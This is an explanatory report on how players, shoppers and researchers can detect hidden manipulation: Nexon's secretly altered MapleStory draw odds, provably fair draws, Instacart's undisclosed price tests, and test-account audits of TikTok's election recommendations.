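A large sample would not be enough by itself, since Dupourqué had one and still could not separate the effects of matchmaking from those of players' moods or differences in skill. Randomly assigning players to two groups removes most of this uncertainty, because the groups then differ only by chance and in the setting that the company changed.

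Companies can measure the effects of difficulty adjustment in the same way. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) studies a field experiment at a large game company. An earlier draft (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2023) describes how the company followed over 300,000 players of a free puzzle game for 12 weeks. The company gave increasingly easy puzzles to players it considered likely to leave, except for a randomly chosen group whose puzzles stayed the same. The draft concludes that changing the difficulty can turn such players into "profitable customers". A player who finally solved a puzzle could not tell whether they had improved or the puzzle had become easier.

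Even if players pooled thousands of match histories, they couldn't repeat a comparison like Activision's without the *assignment log*, the company's record of which user got which version. With the log, they could sort the histories into the two groups and look for differences in blowouts or quitting, even if each player had played only a few dozen matches. Activision released its charts and conclusions but not the log.

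## MapleStory: odds changed in secret, and draws that players can verify

For almost ten years, players of MapleStory, an online role-playing game from the Korean company Nexon, paid for random draws in which some of the best results could not appear. They did not find out until Nexon told them, even though such draws should be easier to test than matchmaking. No opponent affects the result, one draw does not influence the next, and a single probability describes how often a prize should appear.

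Players made the draws with an item called a Cube. Equipment in MapleStory can have three bonus properties, such as extra damage against boss monsters, and a Cube replaces them with new ones chosen at random. According to KED Global's *Nexon fined over MapleStory in-game item selling* (2024), players paid about 2,000 won ($1.50) a draw, and Nexon sold 550 billion won's worth of Cubes between September 2010 and March 2021. That comes to roughly 275 million draws.

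### What Nexon changed

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, published a history of the changes in January 2024. When Nexon introduced Cubes in May 2010, every property had the same chance of appearing. On 15 September 2010, Nexon made the popular ones rarer. 신 reported for the Korean broadcaster JIBS that Nexon made certain results impossible from 4 August 2011 to 4 March 2021. In August 2011, Nexon also published a notice saying that it had not changed how Cubes worked.

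Nexon described the impossible results more exactly in March 2021, in notices that a fan site translated as *Restoring Customers’ Trust, Cube Probability and Logic, & Further Compensation* (2021). Five properties, including boss damage, could fill at most two of the three lines on a piece of equipment, and two others could fill only one. A player who wanted boss damage on all three lines could never get it from a Cube. Nexon said it had set these limits in August 2011 to keep the game balanced.

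That may be true, since three lines of boss damage would make a character very strong. But a limit on strong combinations works just as well when players know about it. Nexon also had a financial reason to keep the limit secret, because Cubes brought in about 30% of MapleStory's revenue and players who don't know a result is impossible keep buying Cubes to get it.

The KFTC found evidence that the silence was deliberate. Nexon issued 449 notices during those years, some about trivial changes, but never mentioned the worse odds. It also instructed staff internally to hold back answers to questions about odds, because a quick reply would only bring the customer's next question sooner. Players could not have found such evidence of intent by counting draws.

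### What players could measure

Players had been testing MapleStory's odds for years because Nexon published none. *Learnings From The Case of Maple Refugees* (Park, Denoo and colleagues, 2023) describes how they spent real money on repeated draws, combined the results and used them to decide what equipment was worth. In February 2020, an anonymous player posted a chart of estimated odds for "additional options", a separate system that also adds random properties to equipment.

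On 18 February 2021 Nexon announced that all additional options would now have the same probability, and players inferred that the probabilities had previously been unequal. Nexon said it was correcting an error that had made the strength property come up more often than others. Players had built a market on the assumption that Nexon made some results rarer on purpose. They were right that some results were rarer, but they could not tell from their data whether Nexon intended this.

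The announcement set off a revolt. Players raised about 8 million won within an hour to send trucks with protest messages to Nexon's headquarters and the National Assembly, and many pledged to stop spending. On 5 March Nexon published the odds for Cubes, and with them the limits on repeated properties. (Park and colleagues place the limit on boss damage in the additional options, but Nexon's notice is about Cubes.)

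So the impossible results came to light through a protest about a change to a different system. None of these accounts attributes the discovery to a count of Cube draws.

The KFTC's inquiry began after the disclosure, according to a Nexon apology that TechRaptor summarised. It also found that Nexon had secretly lowered the odds for Black Cubes, which went on sale in July 2013 and could raise equipment to the highest grade. The chance of this was 1.8% at first, and Nexon cut it in 2013 and again in 2016. In March 2021 Nexon had told players that it had found no changes to the Cube odds apart from one announced event. It had based that check on game logs from the second half of 2020, which could not reveal cuts made years earlier. Some older records may no longer exist, because Nexon said when it compensated players that it kept logs for only two years.

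| What players did not know | When it began | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Some additional options were more likely than others | Not stated | Players estimated the odds by February 2020, and Nexon confirmed the difference a year later |
| Some Cube results were impossible | August 2011 | Nexon's disclosure, March 2021 |
| Nexon had cut the odds of popular Cube results after launch | September 2010 | The KFTC's findings, January 2024 |
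| Nexon had cut the Black Cube upgrade chance | 2013 | The KFTC's findings, January 2024 |

### How many failures would have been suspicious

Suppose a player believes that a result has probability p. If that is correct, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n reaches about 3/p.

| Believed chance | Failures needed | Cost at 2,000 won a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 600,000 won |
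| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 6 million won |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 60 million won |

These chances are illustrative, but the better results on a Cube would have been rare even without any limit. If boss damage had a one-in-ten chance on each line, it would fill all three lines on average once in 1,000 draws. A player who had spent a million won without seeing it would have had no reason to suspect anything.

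Players also did not know what chance they were supposed to have. Someone who fails 299 times can reject a chance of 1% or more, but it could still be 1 in 1,000. After n failures, the highest plausible chance is about 3/n, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A single success, however, would prove that the result was possible.

An impossible result is easier to detect than one that has become rarer. If the true chance of a prize were half the advertised 1%, a player would need about 2,600 draws to have 80% power to detect the difference, nearly nine times as many as for a prize that never appears. Black Cube buyers had no advertised chance to compare with, so they would have needed one set of draws from before a cut and another from after it. To detect a fall from 1.8% to 1%, for example, they would have needed about 3,400 draws in each set, costing about 13.5 million won in total.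 They would also have had to guess when the cut took place, and according to 신's report the chance went down continually, which would have made any comparison less clear.

### Pooling draws, and who reports them

Pooling makes this much cheaper. If 300 players each contribute one draw that they were going to make anyway, the group can test a believed chance of 1% at no extra cost. But complete records are hard to get. Suppose a prize has a 1% chance and the community makes 10,000 draws, of which about 100 win. If every winner posts the result but only one loser in five does, the win rate among posted results will be about 4.8%. If the company then halves the real chance, the posted rate will fall to about 2.5%, which is still well above 1%. Players could notice the fall, but only if people kept posting at the same rates as before, and they tend to report more losses once a rumour of rigging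 has started.

Totals posted by players who drew until they won cause a similar problem if players who gave up never post theirs. The odds on Cubes also differ between types and levels of equipment, so for a pool to be useful, players need to record what each draw was for and when it happened. The simplest protection is to have players sign up before they draw and submit every result afterwards, ideally with video.

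Selective posting does less damage when a prize is impossible, and it can even help. Players like to show off rare results, so if nobody has ever posted one, that is evidence that the prize is impossible. Even if fair Cubes had produced three lines of boss damage only once in a million draws, 275 million draws would have yielded about 275 examples. If only a tenth of those draws were on equipment that could carry that property, there should still have been more than two dozen. The absence of a single genuine screenshot after ten years was probably the best statistical evidence available to players, and it was free to collect. To use it, someone had to think to look for that particular combination and know roughly how many Cubes people had opened.

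In an event in another Nexon game, the shooter Bubble Fighter, players used "magic needles" to get a golden number card. According to the KFTC, Nexon had announced that using needles would produce the card, but had set the chance to zero for anyone who used fewer than six. The overall success rate in players' pooled records would have hidden this rule, but sorting those records by number of needles used would have made it obvious.

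### The fine, the courts and the disclosure law

The KFTC fined Nexon 11.6 billion won for its conduct in both games. KED Global called this the largest penalty under Korea's e-commerce consumer protection law, but the fine was only about 2% of Cube sales. Within a week, Nexon announced it would stop selling Cubes and let players reset properties with in-game currency, according to Asia Business Daily's *Over 10 Billion Won Fine Imposed*.

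Players also recovered some money. In November 2024 the Supreme Court ordered Nexon to return 5% of the 11 million won that one player had spent, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court rules against Nexon in suit over deceptive practices* (2024). Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025) adds that Nexon paid about 21.9 billion won after the Korea Consumer Agency mediated on behalf of about 5,800 users.

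Nexon is contesting the fine. It calls its conduct a simple omission and says it had no legal duty to publish odds before March 2024, according to Inven Global's *Nexon’s MapleStory Appeals Fine as Seoul High Court Resumes Hearing in April*. The KFTC replies that hiding information that matters to buyers was already illegal. "Omission" fairly describes the unannounced changes but hardly fits the August 2011 notice, in which Nexon denied making any. The Seoul High Court had postponed its ruling three times by July 2026 (NewsTomato, *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 116억 과징금 선고 9월로 연기*, 2026). It then reopened the arguments and set a new hearing for 28 October (정, *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 소송 장기화···28일 다시 법정으로*, 2026).

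The protests also helped to change the law. Since 22 March 2024, game companies in Korea have had to publish the odds of paid random items. The law firm Yoon & Yang's newsletter *문체부, 확률형 아이템 확률 정보공개 관련 해설서 발표* (2024) explains that official guidance exempts only items that players get entirely for free, so a draw that uses in-game currency still counts if players can buy the currency. The firm's *Punitive Damages and Other Special Legal Provisions* (2025) describes a further amendment that has allowed triple damages and reversed the burden of proof in lawsuits over such items since August 2025.

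Published odds give players the baseline that MapleStory's players lacked, but they can be false. In September 2026 the KFTC warned the mobile game developer 111percent for telling players that all pets within a grade were equally likely when they were not, according to 김 (2026), in *'랜덤다이스·운빨존많겜' 111퍼센트, 확률형 아이템 균등 확률 거짓 고지로 '경고'*. It had fined five other companies 2.5 million to 10 million won in 2025 for false or deceptive statements about chance-based items. Players can test such a claim with fairly few draws. If a grade contained ten pets and one came up half as often as promised, about 240 draws would usually be enough to detect it, provided players already suspected that pet. Fines this small give companies little reason to check their own odds, so the threat of triple damages may matter more.

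### Faults in newer MapleStory games

Nexon ran into similar trouble with MapleStory: Idle RPG, a mobile game released in November 2025. Players noticed that paying for more attack speed seemed to make no difference beyond a certain point. They examined recordings frame by frame and found that raising the displayed speed from 66.76% to 99.99% changed nothing, according to Sports Kyunghyang's *Nexon offers ‘full refunds of all post-launch payments’ amid probability controversy* (2026). Kotaku reported that a player who had spent about $8,500 made the complaint public on Reddit on 23 January 2026, less than three months after launch. Because attack speed involves little or no chance, players can detect this kind of problem from a few recordings, while a problem with random odds might go undetected even after thousands of draws.

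The same game also had a coding error in a random draw, which kept the highest value of a paid upgrade from appearing for about a month after launch, according to Inven Global's *Nexon CEO Daehyun Kang Takes Direct Control of MapleStory*. Nexon fixed the error without telling anyone, and players learned of it only afterwards, as reported in GosuGamers' *Nexon apologises for MapleStory probability error, announces full refund for players*. On 28 January Nexon apologised for hiding the correction and offered to refund everything players had spent since the launch. An association of game users had filed a complaint with the KFTC the day before and withdrew it after the offer.

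Nobody has shown that Nexon intended either fault, and errors do not always benefit the company. In April 2026 MapleSEA (2026), the service that runs MapleStory in Southeast Asia, announced that items meant to drop 1% of the time had been dropping at a rate of about 1.16%. A player would need around 30,000 attempts to reliably detect a difference that small.

After the 2021 protests, Nexon promised a "real-time monitoring system" that would let players confirm that its random draws were working properly. Such a system can catch honest mistakes, but if the company supplies the figures, players still have to trust it not to edit them.

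### Draws that players can check themselves

A "provably fair" draw removes the need for that trust. Online casinos that take cryptocurrency use the method widely. It relies on a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short code called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but in practice nobody can work out the text from its hash or find a second text with the same hash. An operator can therefore commit to a secret without revealing it by publishing its hash.

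Take a draw with 100 equally likely outcomes, numbered 0 to 99, in which only 0 wins.

1. The operator picks a secret number, say 73, and attaches a long string of random characters to it. Without the string, anyone could hash all 100 numbers and see which one matched. The operator publishes the hash of the number and string together.
2. The player saves the hash and then picks a number, say 58.
3. Both sides add the two numbers and keep the last two digits. Here 73 + 58 = 131, so the outcome is 31 and the player loses.
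4. The operator reveals 73 and the string. The player hashes them, confirms that the result matches the saved code and repeats the addition.

If the player had picked 27, the sum would have been 100 and the player would have won. The operator could not then have claimed that its secret was 74, because 74 would not match the published hash. The player could not have known that 27 would win without knowing the secret. As long as one side picks at random and neither knows the other's number in advance, all 100 outcomes are equally likely.

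Real systems use long "seeds" as the numbers, and they usually combine the two seeds and a counter in a second hash instead of adding the numbers. The operator can then use one pair of seeds for many draws and reveal its own seed at the end.

With this method a player can verify a single draw without comparing it to hundreds of others. Players also don't have to check every draw. If the operator rigged 1% of them and players checked 299 at random, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one rigged draw. The arithmetic is the same as for the impossible prize, but a mismatched hash proves cheating, whereas a long run of failures might still be bad luck.

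The method works only if the player chooses the second number, and many people will let the operator's app choose it for them. An operator that knows the app will send 58 can choose any secret except 42, so the player will never win even though every check succeeds. An operator could also claim a technical fault and cancel draws it was about to lose, so players need a record of draws that were never completed.

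A draw can be carried out correctly and still offer players bad odds, because the operator decides which outcomes win. It can publish a table in which the best prize has a one-in-a-million chance or does not appear at all. Even so, a published table would have helped MapleStory's players, who could have searched it for three lines of boss damage and seen that the combination was missing before they bought any Cubes.

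The proof also doesn't cover anything that happens before the draw. An operator might show one customer a game with good odds and another a game with poor ones, or offer discounts to people who seem about to quit, and every draw would still pass the check. To detect this steering, customers would have to compare the games and offers they received.

### Extending the proofs to feeds

A social media feed has no public table of prizes. Its order depends on users' private data and on a model that the company wants to keep secret, so the company cannot reveal everything afterwards. *Zero-knowledge proofs* may solve this problem by letting one party prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used.

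In 2023, after Twitter (now X) published part of its recommendation code, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed using such proofs for its feed. Twitter would publish a cryptographic commitment to its ranking model, much as the operator publishes the hash of its seed. Twitter could then prove that a post's score came from that model, so users could check that nobody had secretly swapped in another.

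The main obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. Kang's group reported in 2024 that proving one run of Twitter's ranking model took several minutes on a large server, although checking the finished proof took a fraction of a second. Twitter had said it chose each feed from about 1,500 candidate posts, so proving all of their scores separately at that speed would take days of computing per feed.

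The computation needed for such proofs has been falling. A system called zkLLM, also from 2024, could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, hundreds of times as many as Twitter's ranking model, in under 15 minutes. Proving every feed for every user would still have taken far too much computation with either system, but a company could use them for spot checks. If users or a regulator chose which scores to check after the company had committed to the results, the company could not know in advance which scores it could safely falsify.

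Even a proof that was easy to produce would leave much of a feed unchecked. The company could remove a post before the model scored it, or feed the model false information about a user, unless it had also committed to those inputs. It could also build a preference into the model. The proof would then show that the company had applied the same model to everyone, but users still wouldn't know what the model was designed to promote.

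## Instacart: shoppers compare prices at the same moment

Two people's feeds are supposed to differ, so a difference between them proves little. Shoppers generally expect a store to charge everyone the same price for a carton of eggs, and two shoppers can check this by comparing the prices they see at the same time. In September 2025, volunteers did this on Instacart, an American service for ordering groceries from local stores, and found five prices for the same eggs.

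### Why one shopper cannot find a price test

If a shopper paid $4.28 for eggs last week and sees $4.79 today, the store may have raised its price or ended a promotion, or the shopper may have picked another branch. Checking the shelf price would not reveal a test either, because some retailers charge more on Instacart than in their stores. A year of receipts would show many price changes, but not which ones other customers also saw. If the company kept the shopper in the same test group all year, the test might not cause any of those changes.

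If a seller charges everyone the same, two shoppers who look at the same item in the same store at the same moment will see the same price, because anything that moves the price for everyone affects both equally. This comparison has almost no noise, so a single genuine difference is strong evidence that the seller is charging shoppers differently. No single League of Legends match could provide evidence that strong, and neither could prices that a thousand shoppers each reported from a different day, since the price may have changed for everyone between reports.

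Shoppers can still miss a price test if they all happen to see the same price. If half of all shoppers see each of two prices, the chance that a group of n shoppers sees both is 1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or 50% for two shoppers and 99.8% for ten. If one price is shown less often, the group needs more shoppers to have the same chance of finding it.

| Shoppers comparing | Half see each price | 10% see the rarer price | 1% see the rarer price |
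|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 65% | 10% |
| 40 | almost 100% | 99% | 33% |
| 300 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

### The September tests

Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic think tank, ran the study with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the nonprofit newsroom More Perfect Union. They held five tests, each at one store, covering three Safeways and two Targets. In four of the tests, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, selected the same store in Instacart and filled their carts with the same 18 to 20 items. At the end of the call, they took screenshots of the prices and left without buying anything.

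For the fifth test, the volunteers sat together in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C. The results looked the same as in the online tests, so the price differences were probably not due to where people were shopping from.

Although 437 people reported prices, only 193 records were usable. Some people had missed a screenshot, and others had chosen the wrong package size or store. Losing more than half of the records would seriously weaken an estimate of how many Instacart customers see each price. It matters much less for showing that several prices existed, because discarding records cannot create a price difference between those that remain.

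Of the items tested, 74% had more than one price. On those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on who was looking. (The 74% describes the study's shopping lists, which were mostly packaged staples, and the share across a whole store could be different.)

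Shoppers in the study fell into distinct groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly all of them belonged to one of seven groups. About a quarter had the lowest total, $81.24, and 5% had the highest, $86.78. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation by two of the investigators, reports four to eight groups per store. A price change partway through the hour might explain two prices for one item, but it does not explain this pattern. Random mistakes with screenshots are also unlikely to produce whole baskets that match to the cent.

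Sometimes shoppers saw the same price but different discounts. At one Washington Safeway, every volunteer saw Heinz ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59. A shopper alone would have seen an ordinary discount and had no reason to doubt its size.

In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found signs of similar tests at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. Checking two products is usually enough to detect a retailer that tests most of its range, but if a retailer tested only one item in ten, there would be an 81% chance that neither product was being tested. The check is therefore good evidence of testing at those four retailers, but only weak evidence that the other 11 weren't testing.

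### Who saw the higher prices

Comparing screenshots shows that prices differed, but not why a particular shopper got a particular price. The investigators asked volunteers about their age, race, gender and income and, in the Target tests, how often they used Instacart. They looked for links between these traits and prices, one at a time and in combination. The differences they found were small and not statistically meaningful.

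A sample of 193 could have missed a modest link. The percentages published for the Target in North Canton, Ohio, imply that basket totals there had a standard deviation of about 2.5%. If the other stores were similar, a comparison of two equal halves of the sample had 80% power to detect an average difference of about 1% in basket price. For a minority that made up a tenth of the volunteers, the detectable difference would have been about 1.7%. The analysis of Instacart use was weaker because it covered only the two Target tests, which had around 90 people, and it could reliably detect a difference of about 1.5%.

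So Instacart is unlikely to have charged, say, the richer half of these volunteers 3% more for their groceries, but the analysis could easily have missed a difference of half a percent. The survey also did not record what people usually bought, so the analysis would probably not detect software that charged someone more for their favourite cereal and less for crackers they rarely buy. Those differences could cancel out in the average basket.

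More than a decade earlier, *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, 2014) compared what over 300 real users saw on 16 shopping and travel sites. Each time a user searched, the researchers' software ran the same search from two browsers with no history. Differences between those two browsers measured the noise, and the researchers looked for users whose results differed by more than that. They found some form of personalization on nine of the sites.

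This design can overlook a random price test. If the seller happens to put the two fresh browsers into different groups, the test looks like noise. The researchers did find random tests by studying accounts they controlled. Expedia and Hotels.com were sorting visitors into groups, and some groups saw more expensive hotels near the top of the results.

Someone could combine the two methods on Instacart by creating pairs of accounts, giving one account in each pair a history of expensive purchases, and having both fill the same basket at the same moment. If prices were otherwise random, with the spread seen in North Canton, they would need about 390 pairs to reliably detect an average price difference of 0.5%. Researchers have also used paired accounts on social media feeds, which are far noisier.

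### Instacart's answer

Instacart told the investigators that it assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and location, and that the tests used no personal or demographic data. The study's results are consistent with this. But Instacart also said that brands advertising on its platform may use data on customers' behaviour to decide on discounts.

Gardner and Gedye contrast Instacart's account with patents that describe grouping customers by purchase history, age and income. Instacart replied that patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". These patents, like Electronic Arts' patent on difficulty adjustment, are weak evidence of what the company did. The log of which customers were assigned to which group, and the code that assigned them, would show whether the groups depended on personal data.

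Instacart also said that retailers set and control their own prices, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate its prices on Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a mark-up, and that during the study it had been testing how large the mark-up should be.

Instacart's claim that most customers see the standard price is harder to judge, because screenshots cannot show what the store would have charged without a test. Gardner and Gedye counter the claim with the finding that 92% of shoppers would have paid more than the lowest price, but that figure comes only from the Seattle Safeway, and both statements could be true. At that store, 62% of volunteers saw Wheat Thins at $4.89, the highest of four prices. If $4.89 was the standard price, most volunteers did see it, and the others got a lower one.

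The clearest evidence of purpose came from emails and investor documents. TechSpot's *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries* reports that Instacart inadvertently confirmed in emails with Costco that it used "smart rounding", a tool that makes small price changes to see how customers respond. According to investor documents, the tool brought large grocers millions of dollars in extra sales a year.

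On 22 December 2025, thirteen days after the study came out, Instacart announced that it was ending all tests of item prices. It said two families shopping for the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that retailers had been able to buy the testing service since 2023 and that Instacart would not say how many customers it had affected.

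Ten volunteers with phones could catch Instacart breaking its new promise if it split shoppers evenly between two prices. But the promise does not cover promotions and discounts, which Instacart said it would still let retailers and brands test, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Two families may therefore see the same price and still pay different amounts.

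### What the $1,200 figure means

The study's best-known number is $1,200 a year. Instacart estimates that a household of four spends $17,424 a year on groceries, and 7% of that is about $1,220. The study's summary fairly calls this a "cost swing", because it is roughly the gap between a household that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest.

Elsewhere the study calls it extra spending, and so did news reports. In *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows*, Lozo (2025) wrote that the pricing can cost shoppers an extra $1,200 per year. But most households would fall between the two extremes. At the Target in North Canton, where nearly 63% of volunteers got one of the two lowest totals, the average total was only about 2% above the lowest. For a household of four, that comes to about $350 a year.

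Even the $350 figure is correct only if everyone would have paid the lowest price without the test. A seller setting one price for everyone might have chosen a higher one, so we can't tell from the study whether the tests raised the average bill.

How much a household loses also depends on how long it stays in the same group. Suppose a household spends about $335 a week, and its basket has two possible prices that are 7%, or about $23, apart. If the software assigns the household one price for the whole year, it will pay about $610 more or less than the average household. If the software instead picks one of the two prices at random each week, the expensive and cheap weeks will partly cancel out, and the household will typically end the year about $85 from the average. Only about one household in twenty will be more than $165 away.

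Each volunteer compared prices only once, so the study's data can't distinguish these possibilities. Instacart described the tests as short-term, which suggests that few households would have stayed in an expensive group all year. Repeating the comparison every week with the same volunteers would have provided better evidence. If each volunteer were randomly reassigned every week, with equal odds of the higher or lower price, only about one in 1,024 would get the higher price ten weeks in a row. Reassignment would tend to even out what households pay over time, but it would not reduce the sellers' total income, because one household's cheap week does not refund another's expensive one.

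Groundwork Collaborative's *Statement From Groundwork’s Lindsay Owens on FTC’s Personalized Pricing Inquiry* (2026) repeats the $1,200 figure ten months after the tests ended. It also lists Instacart among companies that Owens, who runs the think tank, had criticised for "surveillance pricing" and other tactics. Surveillance pricing usually means using personal data to set prices. The study found no signs of this in the item prices, though Instacart's comment about discounts gives critics some basis for the charge.

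### What sellers learn from small differences

Instacart ran the tests with software from Eversight, a company it bought in 2022. A marketing page for the software told retailers that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." The page said each shopper would see small changes on only a few products, which it called "negligible", but that the combined data from many stores "changes the game".

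A rough calculation shows why. Suppose 10% of shoppers who see a box of crackers at $4.59 buy it, and 9.7% would buy it at $4.79. To reliably detect this drop, the seller needs about 157,000 shoppers at each price, or 314,000 in total. Instacart handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024, so it would reach that total in about nine hours if every shopper saw the crackers. The seller would learn that the higher price brings in about 1.2% more revenue, which is within the 1% to 3% increase in sales that Instacart advertised. Each buyer at the higher price would pay 20 cents more and would have no way of knowing that others were offered a lower price.

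One order can also provide data for many experiments. The marketing page described an "orthogonal array" of data points, meaning that the software varies the prices of different products in combinations that let analysts separate the effect of each price. A shopper with twenty items in the cart may be part of twenty price tests at once.

### Disclosure rules and inquiries in 2026

Lawmakers have concentrated on prices that depend on personal data. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a law firm's summary from September 2026, describes the main state rules:

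| State | Main rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Sellers must label prices that an algorithm sets using a customer's personal data | 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland | Large food stores and grocery delivery services may not use personal data to charge a particular customer more for untaxed food | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services may not use personal data to set customized prices, and other businesses must disclose the practice online | 1 July 2027 |
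| New Jersey | Sellers may not use personal data to vary grocery prices | 1 August 2027 |

The Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey rules have exceptions, including for some discounts. New York's legislature passed a broader ban in June 2026, but the governor had not signed it by early September. The New York City Council has since approved its own ban, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

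Truly random price tests would probably fall outside these state rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) compares definitions from Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey, all of which depend on personal data. New York's labelling rule does too. If Instacart's account is true, its item price tests would not have needed a label. A shopper who sees no label therefore cannot conclude that everyone gets the same price.

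Labels also give little information about the size of an effect. New York's label does not tell customers whether their data raised or lowered the price. Connecticut's required wording states that the price was increased, but not by how much. Labels also have to be where people will see them. According to Consumer Reports, New York's attorney general complained in January 2026 that Instacart's disclosures were "buried" on a page that customers could reach only by clicking on fine print.

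The exceptions for discounts may matter because if one shopper pays $4.00 and another $4.60, a seller can call the difference a discount for the first shopper instead of a surcharge for the second. Some laws try to limit this. New Jersey, for example, requires sellers to publish who qualifies for a discount and apply the criteria uniformly.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy in August 2026 that would not ban personalized prices. Where customers would not expect their data to affect a price, sellers should disclose that it does and on what basis, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026). Sellers who don't disclose this are hard to find. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Continues Investigation into Surveillance Pricing Practices* says that consumers often cannot tell whether or how their data affects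 what they pay.

On 28 October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Target, Walmart and Uber, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that the agency can go to federal court if they refuse. The FTC can therefore obtain evidence that screenshots can't provide, such as which data a pricing system uses. But because the inquiry focuses on personal data, the FTC may learn little about price tests that assign customers at random.

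## TikTok and X: test accounts and experiments on feeds

TikTok and X feeds are meant to differ from one user to the next, unlike grocery prices. Testing a feed for a political tilt requires deciding what a feed without a tilt would look like, and there is no agreed answer.

The same feed can look tilted compared with one baseline and neutral compared with another. A chronological baseline, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows, favours people who post often. A baseline ranked by popularity favours posts the platform has already shown to many people. A baseline with equal numbers of posts from each party might ignore what the user enjoys.

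Feeds also respond to what their users watch. Someone who happens to watch one angry video to the end may get more of them, watch some of those too, and end up with a very different feed from a friend with the same tastes. A hundred posts from one feed are therefore weaker evidence than a hundred independent draws. The supply of posts also changes by the hour, so videos about a candidate may become more common only because the candidate gave a speech.

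### How test accounts work

Researchers can control for much of this by running the accounts themselves. A basic test has four steps:

1. Create accounts that are alike in everything the platform can see, such as the type of phone, the location and the sign-up date.
2. Change one trait in half of them, such as the stated age or the videos they watch first.
3. Run several identical accounts in each half. Any difference between these twins is noise.
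4. Collect the feeds over the same hours, and check whether the two halves differ by more than the noise would explain.

The number of accounts usually matters more than the number of posts each account sees. Suppose the share of political posts in identical accounts' feeds typically differs from their average by five percentage points. To reliably detect a three-point difference between two groups, researchers need about 44 accounts in each. For a one-point difference, they need about 390. Longer browsing helps only up to a point, because it may not undo a chance event on the first day that influenced all later recommendations.

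### TikTok before the 2024 election

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. Every week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new accounts, each on its own phone, and made the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each state had three "Democratic" and three "Republican" accounts, and Georgia had three more with no political history.

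On the first day, a partisan account watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported its party. The researchers had matched the two parties' channels by followers and likes. For the next six days, the account watched whatever TikTok recommended, at ten videos an hour.

Only 323 of the 567 accounts produced usable data, because TikTok suspended some as bots and others lost their internet connection. The researchers paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and counted the same number of recommendations for both. Three AI models classified the videos that had English transcripts, about a quarter of the total. In a test sample, the models' majority classification of a video's political stance matched the human reviewers' classification about 96% of the time.

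The final version, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), reports that Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, and that Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content favouring the other side. Both figures appear to be percentage points. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican ones 5.8% of the time, a gap of 8.4 points.

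If videos were independent, a Democrat and a Republican who each classified about 200 of them could usually detect a gap that large. But they would not know how much of the gap came from TikTok and how much from their own habits. The test accounts had only the habits the researchers gave them, so the study is good evidence that TikTok's software responded differently to the two viewing histories, though the reason is harder to determine.

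### What else could explain the difference

The researchers also considered whether Republican videos were more common or more popular. They identified 75 clearly Republican channels and 56 clearly Democratic ones, although these counts may partly reflect what TikTok chose to recommend. To test popularity, they simulated feeds that picked videos at random but gave those with more likes a better chance, then did the same with comments, shares, followers and other measures, for 48 versions in all. Most of the simulated feeds leaned Democratic, and all fell well short of the Republican lean in the real recommendations.

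The comments showed no sign that Democrats are more interested in Republican videos than Republicans are in Democratic ones, which was another possible explanation. Republican comments made up about 13% of those on Democratic videos, and Democratic comments made up about 10% of those on Republican videos, a difference that could easily be chance.

But TikTok has data about viewers that outsiders don't, such as how long they watch each video. If people in both parties watched attacks on Democrats for longer, software that only tried to maximise viewing time could produce this tilt. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a measure that outsiders can't see would have to favour Republican videos to an implausible degree to explain the whole gap, but they cannot rule out such a measure.

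The training videos may have contributed too. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* notes that the Democratic channels more often belonged to officeholders and the Republican ones to independent creators. TikTok's software may therefore have learned that the "Democratic" accounts liked politicians, and shown them politicians from both parties. This would fit the finding that about 27% of the recommendations of Donald Trump's videos went to Democratic accounts, while only 15% of the recommendations of Kamala Harris's videos went to Republican accounts.

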